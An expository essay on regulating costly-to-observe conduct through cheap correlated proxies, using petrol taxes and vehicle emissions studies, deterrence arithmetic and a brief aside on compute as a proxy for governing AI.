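# Regulating a costly-to-observe activity through a cheaper correlated signal

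## The enforcement problem when an act is costly to observe

Regulators often have to control conduct that is expensive to observe. In many of these cases, the conduct leaves a trace that is cheap to record, and the regulator can act on that instead. Car exhaust is a standard example. The harm depends on what each tailpipe emits, which varies with the engine, its age and its state of repair, so measuring it means testing cars one at a time. Petrol sales are far easier to measure, and a car that burns more petrol usually emits more. A government that wants less exhaust can therefore regulate petrol sales, if it accepts that two cars burning the same amount of petrol may pollute by different amounts.

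The United States taxes petrol to pay for roads, and the tax costs much less to collect than a mileage charge would. The Internal Revenue Service collects the federal tax, 18.4 cents a gallon, from roughly 850 registered suppliers, distributors, refiners and blenders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Federal Gas Tax* (2026). Collecting it at the pump would involve some 111,000 petrol stations. A charge on each mile driven could need as many as 256 million collection points, one for each vehicle, by the 2016 count in the Congressional Research Service's *Mileage-Based Road User Charges*. Running the fuel tax costs less than one cent per dollar raised, compared with an estimated 5 to 13 cents for a mileage charge. Measuring each car's emissions would presumably cost even more, because testing an exhaust is harder than reading an odometer.

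The *hidden act*, here emitting, is the conduct the regulator cares about but can observe only at a cost. It counts as hidden even if nobody is concealing it. A *proxy*, or signal, is something cheap to observe that is correlated with the hidden act, such as petrol purchases. An *inspection*, or audit, is a check, such as a test of one car's exhaust, that reveals the hidden act at a cost of c.

Taxing emissions instead of banning excessive ones would not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to measure them. Economists usually recommend a Pigouvian tax, equal to the harm each unit of an activity does to other people. Polinsky and Shavell (1982), in *Pigouvian Taxation with Administrative Costs*, add the cost of monitoring and paperwork to that calculation. In one of their numerical examples, each unit of activity does $5 of harm and the government spends $50 on every firm it taxes.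 The best tax is then $9.88, because the higher rate drives out firms whose activity is not worth the expense of monitoring them. If the firms bear the $50 themselves, the best tax is $5. Where the government's costs grow with the amount of tax it collects, the best rate can fall well below the harm.

### The deterrence condition

The standard analysis of enforcement treats a violation as a gamble. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an article that first appeared in 1968, assumes that a person offends when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write g for the gain from the act, p for the probability that the regulator catches the violator, and F for the penalty, in money. With probability 1 − p the violator keeps g. With probability p the violator ends up with g − F. For a party that is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only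 about the average outcome, the violation is worth

(1 − p)g + p(g − F) = g − pF.

Compliance is worth zero on the same scale. The party therefore complies when

**pF ≥ g.**

The product pF is the *expected penalty*, and it deters the act when it is at least as large as the gain from it. (If the two are equal, the party is indifferent, and the convention is to assume it complies.) Becker does not write the condition in this form, but it follows from his formula if utility is proportional to money.

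Under risk neutrality, a 10% rise in p and a 10% rise in F have the same effect. Becker shows that a party that dislikes risk responds more to the penalty, while one that likes risk responds more to the probability. The studies available to him, which covered seven American felonies, usually found that the probability had the larger effect. In his framework, this implies that those offenders liked risk, at least over the range of punishments they faced. It is unclear how far this applies to companies. Risk neutrality is probably a better approximation for a large firm facing a modest fine than for a burglar facing prison, and it keeps the arithmetic simple.

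### One hundred sites

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 identical sites. Each would gain g = 1 per period by violating a rule, the penalty is F = 10, and an inspection costs c = 1 and always reveals whether the site is violating the rule. The regulator has no information that distinguishes one site from another, so it chooses which sites to inspect at random.

The deterrence condition requires p × 10 ≥ 1, so p must be at least 10%. The regulator therefore has to inspect 10 of the 100 sites every period, at a cost of 10. All 100 sites then comply and the inspectors find no violations, but the regulator must keep paying for inspections because the sites comply only as long as the chance of an inspection stays at 10%. The selection must also be unpredictable, because if the list leaked beforehand, the other 90 sites could violate without being caught.

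Cutting the budget even slightly, to nine inspections, would lower the expected penalty to 0.9. A violation would then yield a net 0.1 on average, and all 100 sites would violate. Real sites differ in how much they gain from violating, so their compliance would fall more gradually. The regulator needs proportionally more inspections if inspectors miss violations. If they detect only half of the violations at the sites they visit, the regulator needs 20 visits to keep p at 10%.

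Whether inspections costing 10 are worthwhile depends on the harm from violations. Becker subtracts the offenders' gains from the harm they do, and treats a fine as a transfer that costs society roughly nothing. Then, if each violation does harm h, leaving all the sites uninspected costs society 100(h − 1), and inspections are worth their cost when h is above 1.1. For n sites, inspections cost ncg/F. This cost rises with the price of an inspection and the gain from a violation, and falls as the penalty grows, which suggests that raising the penalty would save money.

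### Why a very large penalty is not a full answer

The table gives the cheapest inspection rate that still deters, for three sizes of penalty.

| Penalty F | Share of sites inspected | Inspection cost per period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

In the last row, the regulator makes one visit every ten periods and, in theory, every site still complies. Becker concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least when p is close to zero and the penalty is high enough to compensate. He suggests that this saving on enforcement may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction.

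A fine can take no more than the violator is able to pay. A site with assets of 10 loses the same 10 whether the statute provides for a fine of 10 or of 1,000, so for that site p cannot fall below 10%. American fuel-tax fraud in the mid-1980s exploited this limit. *Motor Fuel Tax Evasion*, a 1992 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes "daisy chains" in which fuel changed hands on paper through several companies. One of them, the "burn company", bought the fuel untaxed and sold it as if the tax had been paid. By the time the tax authority tried to collect, the burn company had few or no assets, or had ceased to operate, so a larger fine would not have deterred it. The government can use prison when violators cannot pay, but prison is expensive for the public as well as the prisoner, and the case for high penalties assumed that they were cheap to impose.

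Inspectors also make errors. If they wrongly report a violation at one in twenty of the compliant sites they inspect, a compliant site faces an expected fine of 0.05pF, and complying lowers a site's expected fine by only 0.95pF. With F at 10, the regulator then has to inspect about 10.5% of sites instead of 10%. A larger F leaves the average loss to compliant sites at about 0.05 each per period but concentrates it on fewer of them. At F = 1,000, a wrongly fined site pays a thousand times what it could have gained by violating. Risk-averse owners might well leave the business to avoid the chance of such a fine.

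Proportionate penalties matter for incentives as well as for fairness. Suppose a site can choose between a small violation that gains 1 and a large one that gains 3, and the law caps penalties at 1,000 and already imposes that much for the small violation. At an inspection rate of 0.1%, the expected penalty for either violation is 1, which deters the small one but leaves a profit of 2 on the large one. To deter both, the regulator has to inspect 0.3% of sites, and can then cut the penalty for the small violation to about 333. Economists call this problem marginal deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, treat it, along with mistakes, as an extension of the basic theory. Courts may also refuse to impose a fine a thousand times the gain, and the US Constitution forbids excessive fines.

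A regulator therefore usually reaches some ceiling on F while inspection is still expensive, and after that it can save money only by learning something about the sites without visiting them. This reasoning does not establish that the right penalty is 10.

### Three uses of a proxy

A regulator can charge for the proxy, for example by taxing every gallon of petrol, so that drivers who burn more pay more, whatever their cars emit. It can use the proxy to choose whom to inspect, for example by testing the exhaust of cars whose owners buy unusually large amounts of petrol. Or it can presume a violation from the proxy, for example by treating anyone who buys more than a set number of gallons a year as having broken the emissions limit, unless a test of the car proves otherwise.

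Only the tax requires no exhaust test. The consequences of a misleading signal also differ. The owner of a clean car that uses a lot of petrol overpays a little under the tax, loses an afternoon at the test station under selection, and must prove innocence or pay the full penalty under the presumption. A signal good enough for one of these purposes may therefore be much too crude for another.

A signal may also be easy to collect for one purpose and hard to collect for another. The American fuel tax can be collected from only 850 taxpayers because the government does not need to establish who burned the petrol. Using fuel purchases for selection or presumption would require that information. A trial in Nevada shows roughly how it could be gathered. A transponder in each car communicated with one in the pump, and the system estimated the car's mileage from its fuel purchases and fuel efficiency.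 The Congressional Research Service points out that charging drivers this way nationally would require the federal government to set up thousands of new collection points. That would still be easier than measuring exhaust, but by a much smaller margin than the fuel tax.

### Prediction today and prediction under a rule

People often confuse how well a proxy predicts the hidden act now with whether it will keep predicting the act once a tax, an inspection or a penalty depends on the proxy.

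Petrol use currently tracks car emissions moderately well. Using data on 1,261 drivers and their cars from a 1994 survey, Fullerton and West (2010) estimate in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution* that a petrol tax alone would achieve 62% of the welfare gain from an ideal tax on emissions. Petrol use tracks road wear and congestion less closely. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Alternative Approaches to Funding Highways*, the incentive from a fuel tax can at best be right as a rough average, since a gallon burned on a crowded road harms other people more than a gallon burned on an empty one.

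Evidence of this kind reflects the cars on the road when it was collected, and those cars change over time. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Vehicle Taxes and the Federal Highway Trust Fund* reports that new American cars and light trucks averaged 13.1 miles per gallon in model year 1975 and 27.2 in 2024. At the current tax rate, 10,000 miles of driving would bring in about $140 from the average 1975 vehicle and about $68 from the average 2024 one, while an electric car would bring in little or nothing. Petrol has lost much of its value as a proxy for driving, and a good part of that loss would probably have happened without any tax.

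The rule itself causes other changes. Some are welcome, as when a driver responds to the tax by driving less, and so uses less petrol and produces less exhaust. In the daisy chains, however, the traders sold as much fuel as before and altered only the paperwork that determined who owed the tax. Even a signal this easy to observe needed some design before the government could rely on it. In 1986 Congress responded to the daisy chains by moving the collection point for petrol from wholesale distributors to the terminal, where the fuel is loaded into lorries and railcars, so that fewer companies handled the fuel before it was taxed.

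A correlation measured before a rule exists may not hold afterwards, because the rule gives people a reason to interfere with the proxy. Whether it holds depends on the *concealment cost*, the amount a party must spend to change the proxy without changing the act. This cost can be almost nothing even when the correlation is strong, and it can be high when the correlation is weak. For example, toll roads use the number of axles on a lorry as a proxy for its weight. The number is only a rough guide, since a lorry has the same axles full or empty, but a haulier cannot easily change it on the way to the toll booth.

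### Why AI raises the problem

Governments that want to oversee powerful AI systems face a similar problem, because they can detect large computing facilities much more easily than they can establish what the chips inside are computing. Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that consumes a great deal of electricity, which is why *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes computing power as detectable and quantifiable. But the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one for users, and to tell which, an inspector may need access to software and records that the operator regards as trade secrets. The paper lists leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through computing power. It also warns that some specialised models need little computing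 power and could still be dangerous, so the proxy would miss some of the risk even if no developer tried to evade it.

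## What a charge on a proxy can achieve

Suppose no inspection could reveal the hidden act, so the regulator can observe only the proxy. It can levy a *proxy charge*, which is a tax, fee or fine of t on each unit of the proxy. How much good the charge does depends largely on the *harm rate* k, the harm associated with one unit of the proxy. Harm rates differ between parties, such as the drivers of clean and dirty cars, but everyone pays the same charge per unit.

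### The best single rate

Let party i have harm rate k_i, and assume a charge of t leads it to cut its use of the proxy by t/b units. The number b measures how hard it is to cut back, and for now it is the same for every party.

A party facing the charge gives up the units it values least. The first unit it drops was worth almost nothing to it and the last was worth just under t, so the average is t/2. Dropping t/b units therefore costs the party t²/2b, and it spares other people harm of k_i t/b. What the party pays on the units it keeps is, like a fine, only a transfer. The net gain from party i is

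k_i t/b − t²/2b.

Over n parties this adds up to (n/b)(mean k × t − t²/2), which is largest when

**t = mean k.**

The regulator needs to know the average harm rate, but not each party's individual rate. A one-off study of a sample can provide the average even if routinely measuring every party is not feasible. Setting the charge equal to this average gives a total gain of n(mean k)²/2b.

An ideal policy would charge each party at its own harm rate. Party i would then yield a gain of k_i²/2b, and all the parties together n(mean of k²)/2b. Dividing the gain from the uniform charge by this ideal gain leaves

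**share of the ideal gain = (mean k)² ÷ (mean of k²).**

The share of the ideal policy's benefit that a uniform charge achieves depends only on how widely harm rates vary relative to their average, because the mean of their squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance. The charge achieves the full benefit if every party is equally harmful per unit, and half if the standard deviation of the harm rate k equals its mean.

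The table shows two invented cases. In both, b is 1 and the mean harm rate is 2. Every party starts with at least 11 units of the proxy, so nobody runs out of units to cut.

| | Mild spread | Skewed spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm rates | Half the parties 1, half 3 | 90% of the parties 1, 10% 11 |
| Best uniform charge | 2 | 2 |
| Mean of k² | 5 | 13 |
| Gain per party, uniform charge | 2 | 2 |
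| Gain per party, ideal charges | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Share of the ideal gain | 80% | 31% |

The uniform charge produces the same net gain in both cases. The share is lower under the skewed spread because treating parties differently would achieve much more there. A party with a harm rate of 11 should cut 11 units, but a charge of 2 makes it cut only 2. Each party with a harm rate of 1 also cuts 2 units, when it should cut 1. The cuts by these cleaner parties avoid harm of 2 but give up benefits of 2, so all the net gain comes from the dirtier parties.

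A regulator that misjudges the average and sets the charge at half or one and a half times the right rate still gets three-quarters of the gain from the best uniform charge. At twice the right rate the gain disappears, and a higher charge is worse than having no charge.

### When some parties respond more than others

Parties rarely find it equally hard to cut back. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, gives the general rule: the best uniform charge is a weighted average of the harm rates, and each party's weight is the amount by which its use falls when the price rises by one unit. If party i cuts r_i units for each unit of charge, then

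**t = (sum of r_i k_i) ÷ (sum of r_i).**

A party that would not cut back at any price gets no weight, because the charge cannot reduce its harm.

Suppose the parties with a harm rate of 3 respond twice as strongly as the others. The best charge rises from 2 to about 2.33, and it achieves 86% of the ideal gain instead of 80%. If the cleaner parties respond twice as strongly instead, the best charge falls to about 1.67 and achieves 76%. In *The Welfare Impact of Indirect Pigouvian Taxation*, Knittel and Sandler (2013) describe an extreme case in which owners of clean cars drive the same distance whatever petrol costs. A single tax set at the harm rate of the dirty cars then achieves the ideal outcome, because it does not distort anyone else's driving.

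They also point out that the best charge can be negative. If higher petrol prices made people drive dirty cars more and clean cars much less, a subsidy might do less harm than a tax. A household with two cars, for example, may well shift its driving from one to the other when the price changes.

The weighted average is correct only when demand depends on price alone. If demand also depends on congestion, as when a toll reduces traffic and the emptier road attracts new drivers, Diamond finds that the best price generally differs from the weighted average. A single rate, however carefully weighted, usually falls short of the full optimum. Green and Sheshinski (1976), in *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, start from the established result that the full optimum generally requires taxes at different levels.

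### Doing less of the activity and doing it more cleanly

In one respect, the formula for the share overstates what a proxy charge can achieve, because it treats each party's harm rate as fixed. In practice, a driver can lower that rate by repairing an engine, and a factory can lower it by fitting a filter. Unlike a tax on the harm itself, a tax on the proxy does not reward them for doing so.

Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, distinguish two effects of a pollution tax. The tax raises the product's price, so customers buy less of it (the *output effect*). It also encourages the firm to pollute less per unit (the *substitution effect*). A tax on the firm's output produces only the output effect.

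For example, suppose a site uses 10 units of a proxy, and each unit does harm of 2. With b equal to 1, a charge of 2 per unit reduces its use to 8 units and its harm to 16. A filter costing 5 would halve the remaining harm, reducing the harm to other people by 8. The site will not buy the filter because its bill is 16 either way. If it paid for the harm instead, the filter would save it at least 8 in tax, so it would buy the filter.

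A charge on a proxy works less well when firms can reduce pollution without reducing the proxy. A coal-burning power station can remove much of the sulphur from its smoke with a scrubber, but a plain tax on the sulphur content of coal gives it no reason to install one. Fullerton and colleagues report that Sweden therefore refunded the tax to firms that could demonstrate large reductions in their sulphur emissions. They judged that removing carbon from smoke was too expensive to be practical at the time, so the carbon content of fuel determined carbon emissions, and taxing one was nearly as good as taxing the other. Some European charges on industrial waste water look like pollution taxes but have the weakness of an output tax. They assume the same rate of effluent per unit of output across the whole industry, so a firm that cleans up its own discharge pays the same as before.

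Fullerton and colleagues estimate the loss using a model economy with two goods. The clean good takes only labour to make, while the dirty good takes labour and emissions. Firms can replace emissions with labour, and consumers can replace the dirty good with the clean one. Starting from no environmental taxes, a small tax on the dirty good raises welfare by less than half as much as a small tax on emissions. More than half of the emissions tax's benefit therefore comes from firms changing how they produce.

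That fraction depends on assumed parameters, and Fullerton and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on the most important one, how easily firms can replace emissions with other inputs. The loss grows quickly as this becomes easier, and there would be no loss if emissions were a fixed proportion of output. How easily consumers switch between the two goods makes little difference to the gap between the taxes, at least when any existing output tax is low. The estimate therefore suggests that the loss can be large, but it would be much less than half in an industry with few ways to cut emissions per unit of output.

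In the model, the best output tax equals the best emissions tax multiplied by emissions per unit of output. This is the rule t = mean k again, adjusted for the effect of an existing tax on wages. With the assumed numbers, the best emissions tax is 24% and emissions are half of output, so the best output tax is 12%. The regulator should not raise or lower this rate to compensate for the output tax being a blunter instrument. Gilbert van Hagen, an economist who commented on the paper in the same volume, notes that an output tax leaves the environment dirtier than an emissions tax that has the same effect on prices. The damage from one more unit of pollution may therefore differ between the two taxes, and the rule does not account for this.

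The firms in this model are all alike, so the loss comes entirely from the missing substitution effect, whereas in the two worked cases above it comes entirely from differences between parties. With a real proxy charge, both generally contribute to the loss.

### Evidence from petrol and car taxes

Most of the measurements concern cars. Fullerton and West estimate that a petrol tax secures 62% of the ideal gain, and their method affects how far to trust that figure. They matched cars in a national spending survey to cars that California had tested for emissions. From the 342 usable test results, they estimated how emissions per mile and fuel economy vary with a car's engine size and age. They then inferred each driver's tastes from the choices recorded in the survey and simulated how the same drivers would respond to different taxes.

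Some of their results appear below. They measure a car's "newness" by how many dollars of value a standard car of the same age loses each quarter, so a higher figure means a newer car.

| Policy | Share of ideal gain | Cut in emissions | Miles per driver per quarter | Average newness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 0% | 0% | 3,686 | 181 |
| Ideal emissions tax | 100% | 42.7% | 2,850 | 204 |
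| Petrol tax | 62% | 28.8% | 2,630 | 183 |
| Petrol tax and subsidy for newer cars | 71% | 32.1% | 2,698 | 203 |
| Subsidy for newer cars alone | 20% | 9.7% | 3,697 | 210 |

People drive less under the petrol tax than under the ideal tax, but emissions fall less. The ideal tax costs people with dirty cars the most, and they cut their mileage most. It also encourages drivers to switch to newer cars. The petrol tax reduces mileage more evenly across drivers and barely changes which cars they drive.

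The 62% is probably too high. Fullerton and West treat the emissions predicted from engine size and age as each car's true emissions, so two cars of the same age with engines of the same size always pollute equally per mile in their model. Among the tested cars, engine size and age explained about 64% of the variation in log emissions. The simulation leaves out the remaining variation, including differences in engine maintenance, which a petrol tax cannot target.

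Knittel and Sandler had much better data: roughly 120 million observations from California's compulsory smog checks, which record each vehicle's odometer reading and measured exhaust. This let them estimate how much the owners of clean and dirty vehicles changed their driving when petrol prices moved between 1998 and 2008. They found that the best uniform petrol tax would remove only about 30% of the welfare loss from three local pollutants (carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides), and about 25% in the second half of the period. They also put the figure below a third in the version published five years later, *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation* (Knittel and Sandler, 2018).

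The formula for the share predicts a result this low. Depending on the pollutant, the standard deviation of emissions across vehicles was roughly one to three times the mean. If vehicles are equally responsive, that range implies a share between 50% and 10%. Knittel and Sandler derive a formula for harm rates that follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of very dirty vehicles. The share removed is then e^(−σ²), where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of the harm rate. For this distribution, that equals the square of the mean divided by the mean of the squares. On this reading, the fall from 30% to 25% means that the relative spread between vehicles widened, even as the average vehicle became considerably cleaner.

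Owners of dirtier vehicles also responded more to petrol prices. When prices rose by 10%, owners of the dirtiest quarter of vehicles, ranked by nitrogen oxides, drove about 2.9% less over two years, while owners of the cleanest quarter drove very slightly more. By Diamond's rule, this pattern raises the best tax, which Knittel and Sandler put at around 50% above a tax set at the plain average of the harm rates. It also means that each gallon saved by a petrol tax brings about 90% more health benefit than a calculation that ignores the pattern would show. Late in the period, the extra health benefit was enough to turn a tax of $1 a gallon from a net loss into a net gain, so a petrol tax can be well worth having even if it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

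### Using regression fit to measure the loss

Studies like these need data on how people respond to prices, which regulators often lack. *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies* (Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues, 2018) shows that under some conditions a regulator doesn't need those data. The regulator measures the true harm from each product in a set, then fits a straight line that predicts harm from the characteristic the policy taxes. The line gives the best tax schedule. Its R², the fraction of the variation in harm that the line explains, is also the share of the available gain that the schedule achieves.

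This holds only if the harm from each product does not change with the tax and demand responds roughly linearly. The errors in the tax must also be unrelated to how strongly buyers respond and to which products they regard as close substitutes. The first condition excludes the substitution effect within a product, so the method does not cover filters and repairs.

Jacobsen and colleagues use R² to estimate how much rules based on cars' official fuel economy can achieve. Two models with the same rating can do very different amounts of damage if one typically lasts for many more miles. Across models, the R² between ratings and lifetime carbon dioxide emissions was 0.29, so a policy based on the rating alone recovers between a quarter and a third of what a policy that also considered lifetime mileage would achieve. Random error in the ratings mattered much less than leaving out lifetime mileage.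 A policy based on an older fuel-economy test, which was less accurate than its replacement, still secured more than 95% of the gain.

These percentages are not comparable with the 62% and the 30% for petrol taxes because the baselines differ. Fullerton and West, and Knittel and Sandler, measure the gain over no tax. Jacobsen and colleagues start from a uniform tax set at the average harm, and their R² is the share of the remaining gain that a more detailed schedule captures. By their measure, the uniform charge in the mild case would score 0%, although it achieves 80% of the gain over no charge.

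### Charging several proxies together

The law professor Victor Fleischer argues in *Curb Your Enthusiasm for Pigovian Taxes* that uniform corrective taxes suit far fewer problems than economists tend to suggest. Such a tax is easy to design, he argues, only if everybody does the same harm with each additional unit. Carbon meets that condition fairly well, since a tonne warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and he thinks the focus on carbon has hidden how unusual it is. He expects many food taxes to do little for public health and most taxes on vices to raise money without changing behaviour. He thinks a corrective tax is likely to be the best instrument mainly when harm hardly varies with its source, or when the variation is easy to observe and sort into categories, as with congestion charges.

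The skewed case largely supports his claim. Nine parties in ten pay twice the harm they do on every unit, the worst offenders pay less than a fifth of theirs, and more than two-thirds of the possible gain is lost. However, his claim is about when a corrective tax is the *best* instrument. If the regulator has nothing better, the same charge still leaves society better off than no charge, provided the rate is about right and the parties respond to it.

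A regulator can also meet part of Fleischer's objection by using more than one proxy. If it could observe a second characteristic that explains half of the variation in harm rates, and vary the charge accordingly, the share of the ideal gain would rise from 31% to about 65% in the skewed case and from 80% to 90% in the mild case. The second characteristic helps most when the uniform charge performs worst, which is also when the objection is strongest.

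Varying the rate from one party to another is not always practical. Fullerton and West show that a petrol tax adjusted at the pump to each car's characteristics could match the ideal tax in their model, but they note that drivers might siphon fuel from a clean car into a dirty one, so they examine separate charges, each at the same rate for everyone. Adding a subsidy for newer cars to the petrol tax raises the gain from 62% to 71% of what the ideal tax would achieve. The owner of a brand-new car would receive about $80 a quarter, and the owner of a fourteen-year-old car less than $3. The subsidy restores part of the substitution effect, because drivers now have a reason to choose a cleaner car as well as to drive less.

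In the simulation, the two measures together make the average car almost as new as the ideal tax would. Emissions still fall by less than under the ideal tax, which Fullerton and West attribute to the uniform rates. Uniform rates give every driver the same incentives, whereas the ideal tax cuts mileage most where cars are dirty and influences engine size most where people drive a lot. Knittel and Sandler likewise find that the largest improvement on a uniform petrol tax comes from varying the tax by vehicle type, especially age. Setting a different petrol tax in each Californian county would add less than five percentage points to the share of the loss removed.

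An additional proxy helps only if it carries information that the existing ones lack. Fullerton and West also tried adding a charge on engine size to the petrol tax, but it made almost no difference. The best rate was a tiny subsidy for larger engines, because they burn more petrol per mile and so the petrol tax discourages driving more strongly. Each new charge also gives people something else to change just to reduce their tax.

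Besides charging for a proxy, a regulator can tax or subsidise goods that people use alongside the harmful one or in place of it. For example, cheaper bus fares might reduce exhaust fumes. Green and Sheshinski describe such measures as a possible partial remedy when a direct tax is not feasible, and they give an example in which the best policy uses only indirect measures even though a direct tax is available.

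A regulator that combines charges has to set them jointly. In Fullerton and West's simulation, the best petrol tax is 29 cents a gallon on its own and 27 cents alongside the subsidy for newer cars. The best subsidy is also smaller with a petrol tax, because the owner of a newer car already saves on petrol. They also tested the shortcut of calculating all three rates as if every driver were the average driver. Those rates achieved 61.5% of the ideal gain, slightly less than a well-chosen petrol tax achieves alone.

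## When charging the proxy is better than measuring the act

A uniform proxy charge is less than ideal because clean and dirty parties pay the same rate. A regulator could instead measure the hidden act and charge each party for the harm it does, but it would have to pay for the measurement. Suppose one inspection costs c and reveals a party's harm rate.

### The break-even cost

The best uniform charge equals the average harm rate and yields a gain of (mean k)²/2b per party. Charging every party at its own rate yields (mean of k²)/2b. The difference is Var(k)/2b, where Var(k) is the variance of the harm rates. Measuring costs c per party, so the proxy charge is the better choice when

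**c > Var(k)/2b.**

In the mild case, where half the parties have a harm rate of 1 and half a rate of 3, the variance is 1 and the break-even cost is 0.5. In the skewed case, where nine parties in ten have a rate of 1 and the rest a rate of 11, the variance is 9 and the break-even cost is 4.5. If c is 1, measuring yields a net gain of 1.5 per party in the mild case and 5.5 in the skewed case, while the uniform charge yields 2 in both. The average harm rate does not appear in the condition, so even a very harmful activity may not be worth measuring if harm per unit of the proxy is about the same for every party.

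The regulator can spend much less per party than the cost of an inspection by asking parties to report their own emissions and auditing a random share p of them. If a party pays F for each unit it fails to declare, it does best to report honestly as long as the tax on a unit is no more than pF. Stranlund, Chávez and Villena (2009), in *The optimal pricing of pollution when enforcement is costly*, note that Poland's taxes on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides carry a fine of ten times the tax. With that penalty, auditing one firm in ten is enough, and the break-even cost of a single audit rises to 5 in the mild case and 45 in the skewed one. Under Sweden's tax on nitrogen oxides, violators pay only the unpaid tax plus interest, so a firm that cared only about money would under-report unless detection was almost certain.

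The Swedish tax reduces the need for measurement in a different way. According to Fullerton and colleagues, a heat or power producer without measuring equipment pays on an assumed emission rate that is higher than firms typically emit, which gives cleaner firms a reason to install the equipment. In the mild case, a regulator could copy this by charging 3 per unit to any party that does not prove a lower harm rate. Only the cleaner parties would pay for a measurement, so the regulator would achieve the ideal charges with half the measurements. This raises the value of c below which measurement beats the uniform charge from 0.5 to 1.

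Such a scheme can also produce too much measurement. A clean party that starts with 11 units would gain 18 by proving its harm rate. Of that gain, 14 is tax it no longer pays, which somebody else presumably has to pay instead. The other 4 is the value of the two extra units it uses, which do harm of 2. Society gains only 2, but the party would pay up to 18 for the measurement.

### What the break-even condition omits

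The condition assumes that each party's harm rate is fixed, so it leaves out the value of cleaner production. Under a proxy charge of 2, the site in the earlier example cuts its use from 10 units to 8 but does not buy the filter, which costs 5 and would halve its harm per unit. Under a tax on measured harm, it buys the filter and uses 9 units, because each unit then does harm of 1 instead of 2. The total cost to society, including the filter and the benefits the site gives up, falls from 18 to 14.5. If every site were like this one, the variance would be zero and the condition would rule out measuring at any price, even though measuring would be worthwhile if it cost less than 3.5 per site.

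Fullerton and colleagues left the cost of measurement out of their model. They present the gap they found between an emissions tax and an output tax as an indication of what better measuring technology would be worth.

Measurements also contain errors. If the readings are right on average but have error variance s², and the regulator charges each party whatever its reading shows, the errors cost s²/2b per party and lower the break-even cost to (Var(k) − s²)/2b. An error with a standard deviation of 1 removes the whole advantage of measuring in the mild case, but lowers the break-even cost only from 4.5 to 4 in the skewed case. A regulator that knows how unreliable its readings are can do somewhat better by setting each charge between the reading and the average.

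Collecting a proxy charge also costs money, so the regulator should compare Var(k)/2b with the difference between the costs of collecting a charge on the act and one on the proxy. Smulders and Vollebergh (2001), in *Green Taxes and Administrative Costs*, criticise earlier work for assuming that emissions taxes are prohibitively expensive to run and that other taxes cost almost nothing. They expect the cost of running any tax to depend on how many parties pay it and how hard its base is to measure. The cost also depends on the rate, because a larger bill gives people more reason to evade the tax. Existing arrangements can favour the proxy. When the European Commission wanted to tax carbon dioxide, it proposed building on countries' existing taxes on energy products instead of creating a separate emissions tax.

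Taxing the act may also lead firms to hide it. Fullerton and colleagues warn that a tax on hazardous waste disposal could make matters worse if firms dump waste illegally instead of using a monitored site. This becomes more likely as disposal gets more expensive to police. In 1992 the United States taxed petroleum and 42 chemical feedstocks, the latter at rates between $0.22 and $4.87 a ton, partly because they had been found at contaminated sites. Firms cannot reduce that tax by dumping their waste, although it also doesn't reward them for handling the chemicals carefully.

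### When a charge on output alone is best

A regulator can tax both the proxy and the act. Schmutzler and Goulder (1997), in *The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring*, provide the central result on how to combine the two taxes. In their main analysis, the regulator observes a firm's output for free but pays to monitor its emissions, and it pays more the more firms it monitors. If it monitors no firms, they behave as if there were no emissions tax.

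They find that a tax on emissions alone is usually not the best policy when monitoring is costly. The regulator would have to pay for more monitoring to get every reduction in emissions, when a small tax on output could achieve some of the same reduction without any monitoring.

Schmutzler and Goulder find that a tax on output alone is the best policy when monitoring costs are high enough, firms have few enough ways to cut emissions other than producing less, and the product is easy enough to substitute. If something else serves nearly as well, people lose little when output falls, so society gives up less for a cleaner environment.

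The site with the filter shows why each condition matters. Measuring its emissions is worth 3.5 because it leads the site to buy the filter. If measurement costs 5, the regulator does better by taxing output alone. If no filter exists, taxing emissions has the same effect as taxing output, so even a cheap inspection wastes money.

Suppose customers can easily switch to another product, so that b is 0.25 instead of 1. A charge of 2 then reduces the site's output from 10 units to 2. So little harm remains that a filter costing 5 is no longer worth buying, and measurement adds nothing. If customers had no good alternative, output would stay high under almost any charge, and cleaner production would be the main way to reduce the harm. The second and third conditions therefore determine how much measurement can add, and the first determines whether it costs more than it adds.

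Easy substitution has the opposite effect when harm rates differ between parties. With b at 0.25, the break-even costs in the two earlier cases would be 2 and 18 instead of 0.5 and 4.5, if the parties had enough units to cut. Each party responds more strongly to a wrong charge, so clean parties cut far too much and dirty ones fall further short of what they should cut. A regulator should probably count easy substitution in favour of a proxy charge only if the parties have similar harm rates.

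### Whether some measurement is always worthwhile

Franckx and Kampas (2003), in *"The choice between emission taxes and output taxes under imperfect monitoring": a comment*, reach a stronger conclusion in a special case of the same model. Each firm pays tax on the emissions it declares and risks a fine that depends on its real emissions, its declaration and how closely the regulator monitors it. In this setting, they find that the best policy always combines an emission tax, an output tax and some monitoring.

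Franckx and Kampas make a convincing case against a pure emissions tax. Firms will not declare any emissions unless the regulator monitors them, and because monitoring is costly, the regulator cannot get both output and emissions exactly right. Adding an output tax reduces the total distortion. Schmutzler and Goulder had already given a sufficient condition for this result, and Franckx and Kampas show that in their special case it holds whenever an optimum of the kind they describe exists.

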